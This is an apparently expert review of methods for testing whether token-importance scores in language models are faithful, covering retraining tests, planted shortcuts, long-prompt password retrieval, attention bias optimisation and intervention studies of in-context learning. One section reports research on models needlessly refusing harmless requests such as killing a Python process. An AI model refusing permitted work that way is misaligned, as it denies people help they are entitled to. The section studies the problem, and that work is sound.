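In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test, remove and retrain (ROAR), to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring part of every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the scores identified useful information. They trained five models for each method and each level of removal.

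If accuracy doesn't fall, the scores may be wrong, or the remaining input may contain the same information in another form. Hooker and colleagues note that with completely redundant inputs, accuracy may not fall until the last copy is removed.

Retraining also means testing a new model instead of the original. The test shows whether the removed tokens contained information that the new model can't find elsewhere, but the original model might have relied on quite different tokens. Removing inputs can also add clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained image model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels.

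Results on images suggest that the smoothness of a method's scores also affects how well it does. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a classifier of small photographs kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels, chosen by integrated gradients, had been removed. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and the paper's own method matched the best of them once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind towards blurry maps.

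*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted the test to text and addressed the redundancy problem. Its method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with the retrained model, and masks the next 10%. If a review contains both "great" and "really liked", a faithful method can pick "really liked" once "great" is masked. On an artificial problem with four redundant features, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order, but ordinary ROAR did not.

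They tested two older kinds of model: an LSTM with one attention layer, and RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer with 125 million parameters. The table gives their summary measure as a percentage. Zero means the scores did no better than random masking, and 100 means the first tokens masked held all the useful information. The lengths in the table are for the LSTM, since RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens.

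| Task | Average tokens | Gradient norm, RoBERTa | Gradient times input, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa | Attention weights, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of short reviews | 20 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 15.7 |
| sentiment of long reviews | 181 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 29.8 |
| relation between two sentences | 16 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | 36.5 |
| diabetes in health records | 2,207 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 66.5 |
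| type of anemia in health records | 2,267 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| questions that need one fact | 38 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 66.5 |
| questions that need two facts | 96 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| questions that need three facts | 308 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 77.7 |

No method was best throughout. Integrated gradients did best on sentiment and sentence pairs but worst on the artificial question-answering tasks. However, the uncertainty is large for the three-fact questions and the health records. The ranking also changed with the model. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with the LSTM.

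Performance tended to fall most steeply as the first 10% or 20% of tokens were masked. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the methods are best at ranking the most important tokens and that their rankings become noisy for less important ones.

The test can underrate a method because of an effect called class leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. Any remaining "bad" then indicates that a review is positive, and accuracy can rise. Retraining takes too much compute to use the test on very large models, and exact LOO scores would require even more. One round of scoring for the 8,066 diabetes training records would take about 18 million forward passes.

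### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues chose in advance which tokens a classifier would use. They invented tokens that were not in a dataset, inserted them into sampled texts, and labeled those texts by a rule. They then trained one model on the original data plus these examples and another on the original data only.

On a test set where only the rule predicted the label, the first model was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second was right as often as chance (50%). The first model must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful score should rank them at the top.

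They used three rules. In the first and simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token affects the label only if another special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table shows precision averaged over short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity.

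| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
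| LSTM | LIME, 3,000 masks | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

LIME, the only method here that masks tokens, performed almost the same on both models, but the gradient methods did not. The gradient norm was the best method on BERT and the worst on the LSTM, while gradient times input was much better on the LSTM than on BERT.

BERT's rescaling of its embeddings may explain the weak results for gradient times input. If scaling all the embeddings leaves the output unchanged, the gradients along a path from zero are all proportional to the gradient at the full input. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would then rank tokens the same way as gradient times input, and the two methods did have identical precision on all nine BERT tests. For integrated gradients, the table shows the better results, which came from a baseline of mask tokens on BERT and unknown-word tokens on the LSTM.

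Other small choices also made a large difference. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. LIME generally worked better with the unknown-word token than with BERT's mask token, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the mask token not appearing in fine-tuning. Deleting words gave the lowest average precision.

Exact LOO scores should work well on the two-token rules, because hiding either token breaks the rule. But the planted tokens have no copies, so the design doesn't test LOO scoring on repeated evidence, where it is weakest. Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the alternatives to retraining, but caution that a model may behave differently on texts without the shortcuts. A method that finds an artificial token that fully determines the label may still miss weaker, overlapping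 evidence in ordinary text.

### A password hidden in a long prompt

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with long prompts. They hid one sentence, such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in a long stretch of unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every input token for its effect on the answer.

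Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the question and the sentence containing the password. The rest of the text is irrelevant by design, so an ideal method would have a hit ratio close to 100%. They tested seven existing methods. The table shows hit ratios for five of them on three models, at the shortest and longest lengths in their main comparison.

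| Method | Type | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 → 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 → 10,000 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen-14B, 1,000 → 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | masking | 19.9% → 4.3% | 20.2% → 3.1% | 18.9% → 2.8% |
| TokenSHAP | masking | 17.7% → 5.2% | 15.5% → 3.7% | 16.7% → 3.8% |
| gradient norm | gradient | 11.5% → 2.3% | 10.2% → 1.2% | 9.4% → 1.4% |
| gradient times input | gradient | 12.2% → 1.7% | 13.6% → 1.8% | 10.3% → 1.5% |
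| AT2 | attention weights, fitted to masks | 21.2% → 6.6% | 20.4% → 5.6% | 21.8% → 5.0% |
| equal score for every token | baseline | 7.5% → 1.9% | 7.2% → 0.7% | 8.2% → 0.8% |

AtMan changes the attention that each token receives, and TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from sampled sets of visible tokens. Both masking methods beat both gradient methods at every length in the table. On Llama-2 with 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did worse than giving every token the same score. Every method put most of its total score on irrelevant text, and this share grew with length to more than 94% at 10,000 tokens. In a map of AT2's scores, much of the misplaced weight is on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

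These figures may understate how useful the scores are, because the hit ratio divides by the sum of all scores, including thousands of small ones on irrelevant tokens. Suppose a prompt has 72 relevant tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores 1. The ranking is perfect at any length, but the hit ratio is 24% with 1,000 tokens and 3% with 10,000. AtMan's results on Mistral follow almost the same pattern. This doesn't prove that AtMan ranked the relevant tokens first, but it shows that the hit ratio could have fallen without the ranking getting worse. As prompts got longer, AtMan's hit ratio on Mistral rose from 2.8 to 4.3 times what it would be if every token had the same score.

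The assumption that unrelated text has no effect may also be wrong. If removing a distracting word slightly changes the model's confidence in the password, a small score for that word is correct. Sampling noise probably also scatters TokenSHAP's scores, since the method has to separate the effects of thousands of tokens.

### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues propose a different score. Their attention bias optimization (ABO) adds a number αᵢ to every attention logit for token i, in all heads and layers, and searches for the values that minimise

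−log p(y | x, α) + λ · Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

where y is the answer token, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term favours extra attention to tokens that make the answer more likely, and the second discourages high values everywhere else. The final biases are the scores. The search takes 50 to 200 optimisation steps per prompt, so it uses far more computation than a single backward pass.

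The idea came from prompts that gave three contradictory passwords. The model initially answered with the first, "Yin". As the researchers raised the attention logits for the sentence containing the second, "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it became the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that ABO reaches hit ratios of 39–45% with 1,000 tokens and 15% with 10,000, far above those of the other methods. Part of this lead may come from the penalty, which concentrates the scores on a few tokens. Squaring the scores in the example above would raise the hit ratio from 24% to 55% without changing the ranking.

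A second test depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. It removes the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and checks whether the model can still answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The results below are for Qwen3-14B.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABO | 82.3% | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |
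| AT2 | 82.1% | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| AtMan | 81.8% | 80.9% | 54.1% | 34.1% |
| gradient norm | 80.5% | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
| gradient times input | 80.2% | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| equal scores | 59.0% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

ABO still leads under heavy pruning, so its advantage doesn't come only from concentrated scores. But the gradient methods are within about two points of ABO when half the prompt is removed. Their scores roughly identify which half of a prompt matters, even though their hit ratios are poor.

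Two further tests used the scores to edit prompts for Mistral-7B. Replacing high-scoring words with spaces lowered the average toxicity of its responses from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO and to 0.28 with AT2. Unedited neutral prompts produced negative responses 53.6% of the time, and replacing the highest-scoring word with "negative" raised this to 89.7% with ABO and 80.2% with TokenSHAP. The inserted word itself affects the responses, but it is the same word for every method.

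In the last experiment, the researchers chose the overlooked word in 50 mathematics problems by hand and increased the attention to it, and the model then solved 45 of them. This shows that attention biases can change an answer, but it doesn't test whether ABO's scores would have identified the word.

Even a perfect ABO score would show only where extra attention would make the answer more likely, whereas a LOO score shows how much less likely the answer becomes when a token is masked. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the results can vary from run to run, and that most of their stress test involves looking up a fact rather than reasoning.

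### Agreement with people

Another common test compares high-scoring tokens with passages that people marked as evidence. DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation plausible if people agree with it, and faithful if the model relied on the text the explanation selects. Their results show that a method can do well on one criterion and poorly on the other. Attention weights matched the annotations best on five of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness than gradients and LIME on all seven. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME matched the annotations less well than random scores did (0.544 against 0.594), yet it had the highest comprehensiveness.

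Annotators mark the words that would convince a person, without seeing how the model works. Bastings and colleagues cite film review classifiers that learned to ignore most of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful score would highlight the rating, but this would count as an error if the annotator had marked the reviewer's complaints instead. Conversely, a method that always highlighted emotional words would match the annotations even if the model ignored those words.

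A model can also use text that isn't evidence for the answer. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, a second is the same noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. The second input has no statistical connection with the correct answer, but the model needs it to recover the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressors and objects that many methods give them importance. That importance is correct as a description of what the model computes, but misleading to someone looking for evidence about the answer.

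The same caution applies to evidence-recovery results such as DeltaTrace's. Agreement with a marked passage is evidence of faithfulness only when there is separate proof that the model used the passage, as in the planted-shortcut experiments.

### What theory rules out

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on what scores from complete and linear methods can reveal. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

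The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes these as complex functions with many linear pieces. Under these assumptions, someone who uses the scores to choose between two claims about a model's behaviour may do no better than guessing.

Suppose two models predict loan defaults from income alone, and both give an applicant a risk of 0.30 and the baseline a risk of 0.10. Completeness requires income to have a score of 0.20 in both models. But a small rise in income could lower the predicted risk in one model and raise it in the other, so the applicant can't determine from the score which will happen.

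The theorem doesn't apply to LOO scores because they aren't complete. In the earlier AND case, two tokens scored 1 each, for a total of 2, although their joint effect was 1. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a positive result, proving that simple brute force can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients, and measuring a mask's effect directly is consistent with it.

Even with this exemption, LOO scores don't show how a model responds to other changes to the input. Masking "Lisbon" can lower two models' outputs by the same amount, while replacing it with "Madrid" raises one model's output and lowers the other's. The score uses only the outputs for the original and masked inputs, so measuring the effect of another change requires another run.

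Other results concern correlated inputs, such as repeated facts. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for separate features can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. This supports masking related passages together. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that ranking two collinear features amounts to a coin flip. If a prompt contains two identical mentions of Lisbon, there may be no right answer about which should rank higher.

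### Which tokens do the scores find?

The evidence that high scores point to the tokens a model uses is strongest when the text is short and one distinctive token determines the answer by itself. In film reviews of about 20 to 200 tokens, LIME ranked such a token first at least 98% of the time on both BERT and the LSTM. Gradient norms did as well on BERT, but in the toxicity task they found the token only 37% of the time on the LSTM. Before relying on a gradient method, a developer should therefore test whether it finds a planted shortcut in the same kind of model.

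When a label depends on two tokens together, masking finds about three-quarters of those tokens, but it needs more masks for longer texts. On BERT with 100 masks, LIME's precision for ordered pairs was 0.71 on short reviews and 0.44 on long ones. With 3,000 masks, it rose to 0.77 on short reviews and 0.71 on long ones.

In prompts of several thousand tokens, the scores are more useful for discarding text than for finding the evidence. All the methods in the pruning table could remove half of a prompt with little harm, but they differed widely when only a tenth remained. The results so far are mostly for fact lookup and questions that combine a few facts, so they give little reason to treat a single high score in a long reasoning task as proof that the model used that word.

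The largest gap in the evidence is on exact LOO scores in long prompts. The only similar comparison is the Perturbation baseline in the DeltaTrace experiments, whose results were implausibly low on one task. A direct test would be computationally feasible with a password hidden in a 1,000-token prompt. Repeating the password elsewhere in the prompt would show how much redundancy changes the ranking.

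## Which findings from these scores have interventions confirmed?

Researchers have used importance scores to explain how language models work, including where a model stores what it learns from examples and why it refuses harmless requests. A gradient score only estimates the effect of a change, so testing these explanations requires separate experiments that make the change. The most thoroughly tested explanation is about in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from worked examples in its prompt, without further training.

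### Label words as anchors

Wang and colleagues applied gradient times attention to prompts such as "Review: a moving story. Sentiment: Positive. Review: a dull mess. Sentiment: Negative. Review: I loved it. Sentiment:". Here "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words, and the last colon is the target position, where the model predicts the answer. In each layer, they averaged the scores of three groups of attention edges:

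- text to label: a label word reads from the text before it
- label to target: the target position reads from a label word
- all other edges

The model was GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The four datasets covered film review sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue. Each prompt contained one example per class. Edges from the text to the label words had high scores in the early layers, and edges from the label words to the target position had the highest scores in the late layers. Wang and colleagues concluded that label words act as "anchors" that gather information from the examples in early layers and supply it to the target position in late layers.

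Part of this pattern would appear in any autoregressive model. The text-to-label score is always zero in the last layer, because no later layer can carry information from the label words to the target position, where the prediction is made. A fairer baseline for the late layers would be the other edges into the target position.

A group's average score also doesn't show how many edges the group contains. A prompt of 37 tokens, about the average length for the film reviews, has 666 edges between different positions, and only two run from a label word to the target. Even if each of those two scored ten times as high as every other edge, together they would make up only 3% of the total score.

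To test the early-layer claim, Wang and colleagues blocked attention from label words to earlier tokens, five layers at a time, in GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most probable next words overlapped with the original five. The overlap can show a change even when the label stays the same. In one news example, the label remained "World", but all five of the most probable words changed.

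Blocking the first five layers changed the predictions strongly, while blocking the last five had almost no effect. The weak late effect is partly guaranteed because few layers remain to pass the information on. A control in the early layers gives better evidence, since isolating randomly chosen other words there had little effect.

The claim that the models use the label words in their late layers to make a prediction rests mainly on a correlation. Wang and colleagues used the target position's attention to each label word to predict which label the model would choose. In the late layers of both models, the AUROC was close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. But if earlier layers had already determined that the answer would be "Positive", the late layers might attend to that word without the attention affecting the answer.

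In another experiment, which is closer to an intervention, they discarded most of the example text and kept only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". The table shows the results for GPT-J, averaged over the four datasets.

| What remains of the examples | Same label as with the full prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 56.8% |
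| states of label words and formatting | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| states of random words and formatting | 49.0% | 31.5% |
| the same, best of 20 random sets | 71.1% | 52.3% |
| label words and formatting as plain text | 53.5% | 40.8% |

The second and last rows use the same words, but only the states in the second row come from a run that included the full examples. The states therefore hold information from the examples, and the model can use it. Other words' states hold some of it too, since the best random set lost only 4.5 points of accuracy. The experiment doesn't show which layers the target position uses the states in, because they were available in every layer.

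In a third experiment, they trained a separate multiplier in every head and layer for the target position's attention to each label word. This raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%, so attention to the label words can change the answer. Without a comparison that trains the same number of multipliers on other words, the gain doesn't show that label words matter more than other words.

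### Tests on newer models

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, ran the missing ablation on Llama 3 8B. They cut selected attention edges in the first layer, then extended the cut to higher layers. With four examples and no cuts, the model's average accuracy over six datasets was 68.6%. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points.

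| Edges cut | First 25% of layers | First 50% | First 75% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label word reads from the token before it | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| target position reads from label words | −5.1 | −10.0 | −11.4 | −10.2 |

Random cuts of the same size changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Removing the examples lowered it by 17.9 points, so more than half of their benefit depended on the target position reading from label words. The rest must affect the prediction in other ways.

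These results support the reading step, but they don't show that it happens in late layers. Making the cut in the first half of the layers caused nearly all of the loss, and extending it to the second half added almost nothing. The early cuts may have removed something that late reading depends on, so a better test would leave the early layers intact. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) does this by masking attention to the instructions and examples only from a chosen layer onwards. Applying the same method to the label words alone would show how much the output still depends on them in late layers.

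Cho and colleagues also dispute that information from the example text collects mainly at the label words. They compared the model's hidden states with sentence embeddings from a separate model and found the closest match at the token just before the label, such as the colon after "Sentiment". In their account, information passes from the text to the colon, then to the label word, and then to the target position.

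*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024; later retitled *Label Words as Local Task Vectors*) studies tasks in which no single example defines the rule. In the main task, LLaMA-7B had to answer 0 for strings shorter than six characters and 1 for longer ones. Gradient times attention in a middle layer was highest for attention from the target position to the answers in the examples.

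They tested this by giving the model examples with random answers and replacing the hidden states at the answer positions with states from a run with correct examples. Accuracy reached 66%, compared with 78% for normal examples and 50% for chance. Replacing only the state at the target position, which earlier work had treated as a summary of the whole task, gave 57%. Results on other rules were mostly similar. For tasks like these, the anchor account therefore needs refining, because each answer position holds part of the evidence for the rule and the model combines these parts.

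The most detailed test is by Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using invented labels such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, then copied keys or values from one run into the other to see how much of the difference in margin this reproduced.

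In Qwen3-4B, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the label tokens' keys from the changed prompt, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, lowered it by 2.35 nats. A different sentence of the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats. The label token's state therefore encodes the class of the sentence before it, and later layers use this information.

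Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt acted through the values instead, with the label tokens' values in the same layers carrying 86% of the effect. The keys thus direct the target position's attention to examples of the right class, and the values supply those examples' labels.

These experiments confirm both steps of the anchor account without relying on gradient scores, but they change some of its details. In Qwen3-4B, the label tokens receive the class information in the middle layers, 10 to 23. In Llama-3.2-3B, copying states in the first seven layers had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues found a strong effect in the first five layers of older models, so the layers involved may depend on the model or on what the block removes.

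Gao and Gao also found heads with opposite effects. Removing 20 heads that read from matching labels lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing 24 heads that work against the most recent label raised it by 1.39 nats. The effects of opposing heads like these can cancel out in Wang and colleagues' scores.

When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", a little over half of the margin depended on the examples. The rest depended on the meanings of the words, and the mechanism did not account for it. Wang and colleagues used meaningful labels in all four of their main datasets, but they found the same pattern when they gave the larger LLaMA-33B the labels "A" and "B".

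Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, make a related distinction between attention heads that help the model recognise the task and heads that move its internal state towards the correct label. Ablation and steering experiments supported this distinction.

The evidence for label words doesn't support every use of the same averages. *METER* (2026) compares these averages between correct and incorrect answers to study why models give unfounded or contradictory answers in causal reasoning. A difference between the two groups could cause the errors or result from something that went wrong earlier. Blocking the relevant edges on questions that the model normally answers correctly would help distinguish these possibilities.

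### Alarming words and needless refusals

Shi and colleagues studied needless refusals of requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B to classify requests as safe or unsafe, then used gradient times attention to score the edges from the alarming word to the prediction and averaged the scores. The averages were similar whether "kill" referred to a process or a person. Shi and colleagues concluded that the models use a shortcut, reacting to the word instead of the whole sentence.

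Similar scores don't establish this. The scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether "kill" moved the prediction towards "safe" or "unsafe". Even if it moved the prediction equally far towards "unsafe" in both sentences, the effect of "Python process" could still outweigh it in one of them. The scores also come from classifying a request, which is a different task from answering it.

Shi and colleagues then replaced the alarming word with a mask token and found that the score was usually lower. This repeats the measurement on another word but doesn't show whether the model's answer changed.

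Another experiment measured refusals after replacing words in harmless questions with variables named, for example, "[unethical]", and defining what each variable stood for. On one set of factual questions, refusals rose from 0% to 100% for Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 10% for GPT-4. The alarming words may well be the cause, but the models might also have refused because the altered questions look like attempts to disguise a request. A control with neutral names, such as "[green]", would separate the two explanations.

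The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose doesn't test the single-word explanation either. It computes the next-token distribution with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, then adjusts the output to counteract the difference:

adjusted output = y − α(y − y′)

where y is the output with the safety prompt, y′ is the output without it, and α is usually 2.5. At α = 1, this is the same as leaving out the safety prompt. At 2.5, it moves the output further in the same direction.

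On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-2-7B refused 54.4% with the safety prompt, 38.0% without it and 10.0% with the adjustment, so the safety prompt contributes to needless refusals and the adjustment reduces them. The adjustment leaves every word of the request in place, so it would work just as well if the refusals came from the sentence as a whole rather than from particular words.

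A direct comparison of losses also shows the effect of the safety prompt. Shi and colleagues measured the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of standard refusals. For Llama-2-7B it was 21.9 with the safety prompt and 83.0 without. (The paper's text describes this as a rise in perplexity with the prompt, but the reported values show a fall.) Removing the prompt therefore raises the loss on a refusal by log(83.0/21.9), or 1.33 nats per token, which is a LOO score for the whole safety prompt.

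A similar measurement could settle the question about single words. A researcher could replace "kill" with "stop" in the Python question, make similar changes to a few hundred other requests, and count the refusals. If refusals fell sharply and changing neutral words had little effect, that would directly support the explanation.

### Removing heads from a 66-billion-parameter model

Bansal and colleagues removed about 70% of OPT-66B's attention heads with little loss of average accuracy. This confirms that the model can do without most of the low-scoring heads on the tasks they tested. It doesn't show that each high-scoring head is necessary, because the main experiments always removed the lowest-scoring heads first.

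They also applied the ranking from one task to another, which gives some evidence that the order matters. On COPA, which tests reasoning about causes, and Winogrande, which tests common sense, removing half of the heads did little harm whichever ranking they used. With 70% removed, accuracy fell sharply if the ranking came from ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task with long passages, so the tasks' own rankings were better than one from a dissimilar task. But ReCoRD itself, with 70% removed, did better with a ranking averaged over all 14 tasks than with its own.

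The averaged ranking also worked on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions that was not included in the average. Accuracy stayed within 1 to 2 points of the accuracy with MathQA's own ranking. The gap was larger on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the high-scoring heads overlapped with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what came after it. They took this as a sign that induction heads also help with more complex tasks, but an overlap alone doesn't show that. When Gao and Gao removed the 16 heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3.2-3B, the margin rose by about a nat, because those heads had been suppressing the heads that read from the labels.

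### Distant context and reasoning steps

Comparing losses can also show which parts of a long text depend on distant context. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) introduced LongPPL, which scores the tokens being predicted instead of the tokens in the input. For each token xᵢ, it calculates

gain(i) = log p(xᵢ | all earlier text) − log p(xᵢ | recent text only)

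This gain is a LOO score for all the distant text together, with xᵢ as the target. Suppose a character's name last appeared 20,000 tokens ago. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.60 with the full text and 0.02 with only the recent text, the gain is 3.40 nats. For a word such as "of", the gain may be close to zero. LongPPL calculates perplexity only from tokens that have a large gain and are reasonably probable given the full text.

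Ordinary perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which need little distant context, and it predicts performance on long inputs poorly. LongPPL averages only over tokens selected as needing distant context, and it had a correlation of −0.96 with benchmark performance, negative because lower perplexity is better. The LongPPL paper also gave these tokens more weight in training, which improved results on several benchmarks. This supports their usefulness for training, but it doesn't identify the passage that each token depends on. Finding that passage would require masking parts of the distant text separately.

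*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the importance of sentences in reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. One of its methods lets the model continue from a chosen sentence 100 times, then compares the final answers with those from runs where the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning at that point. If 80% of continuations reach the correct answer with the original sentence and 30% with a different one, the original sentence matters a great deal.

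A second method suppresses attention to a sentence and measures the effect on the tokens of each later sentence. A third examines which sentences receive unusually high attention from the rest of the trace. All three pointed to a small number of influential sentences, usually those where the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

The first two methods are interventions, so this finding doesn't depend on a gradient estimate, but they measure different effects. Suppressing attention leaves the later text unchanged, so a result the model has already restated can still support the answer. Sampling new continuations lets the later text change, so it captures a plan's influence on everything that follows. But a sentence containing an error can get a low score if the model usually corrects it. Sampling continuations also takes a lot of computation, since scoring a 150-sentence trace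 with 100 continuations per sentence requires 15,000 generated texts.
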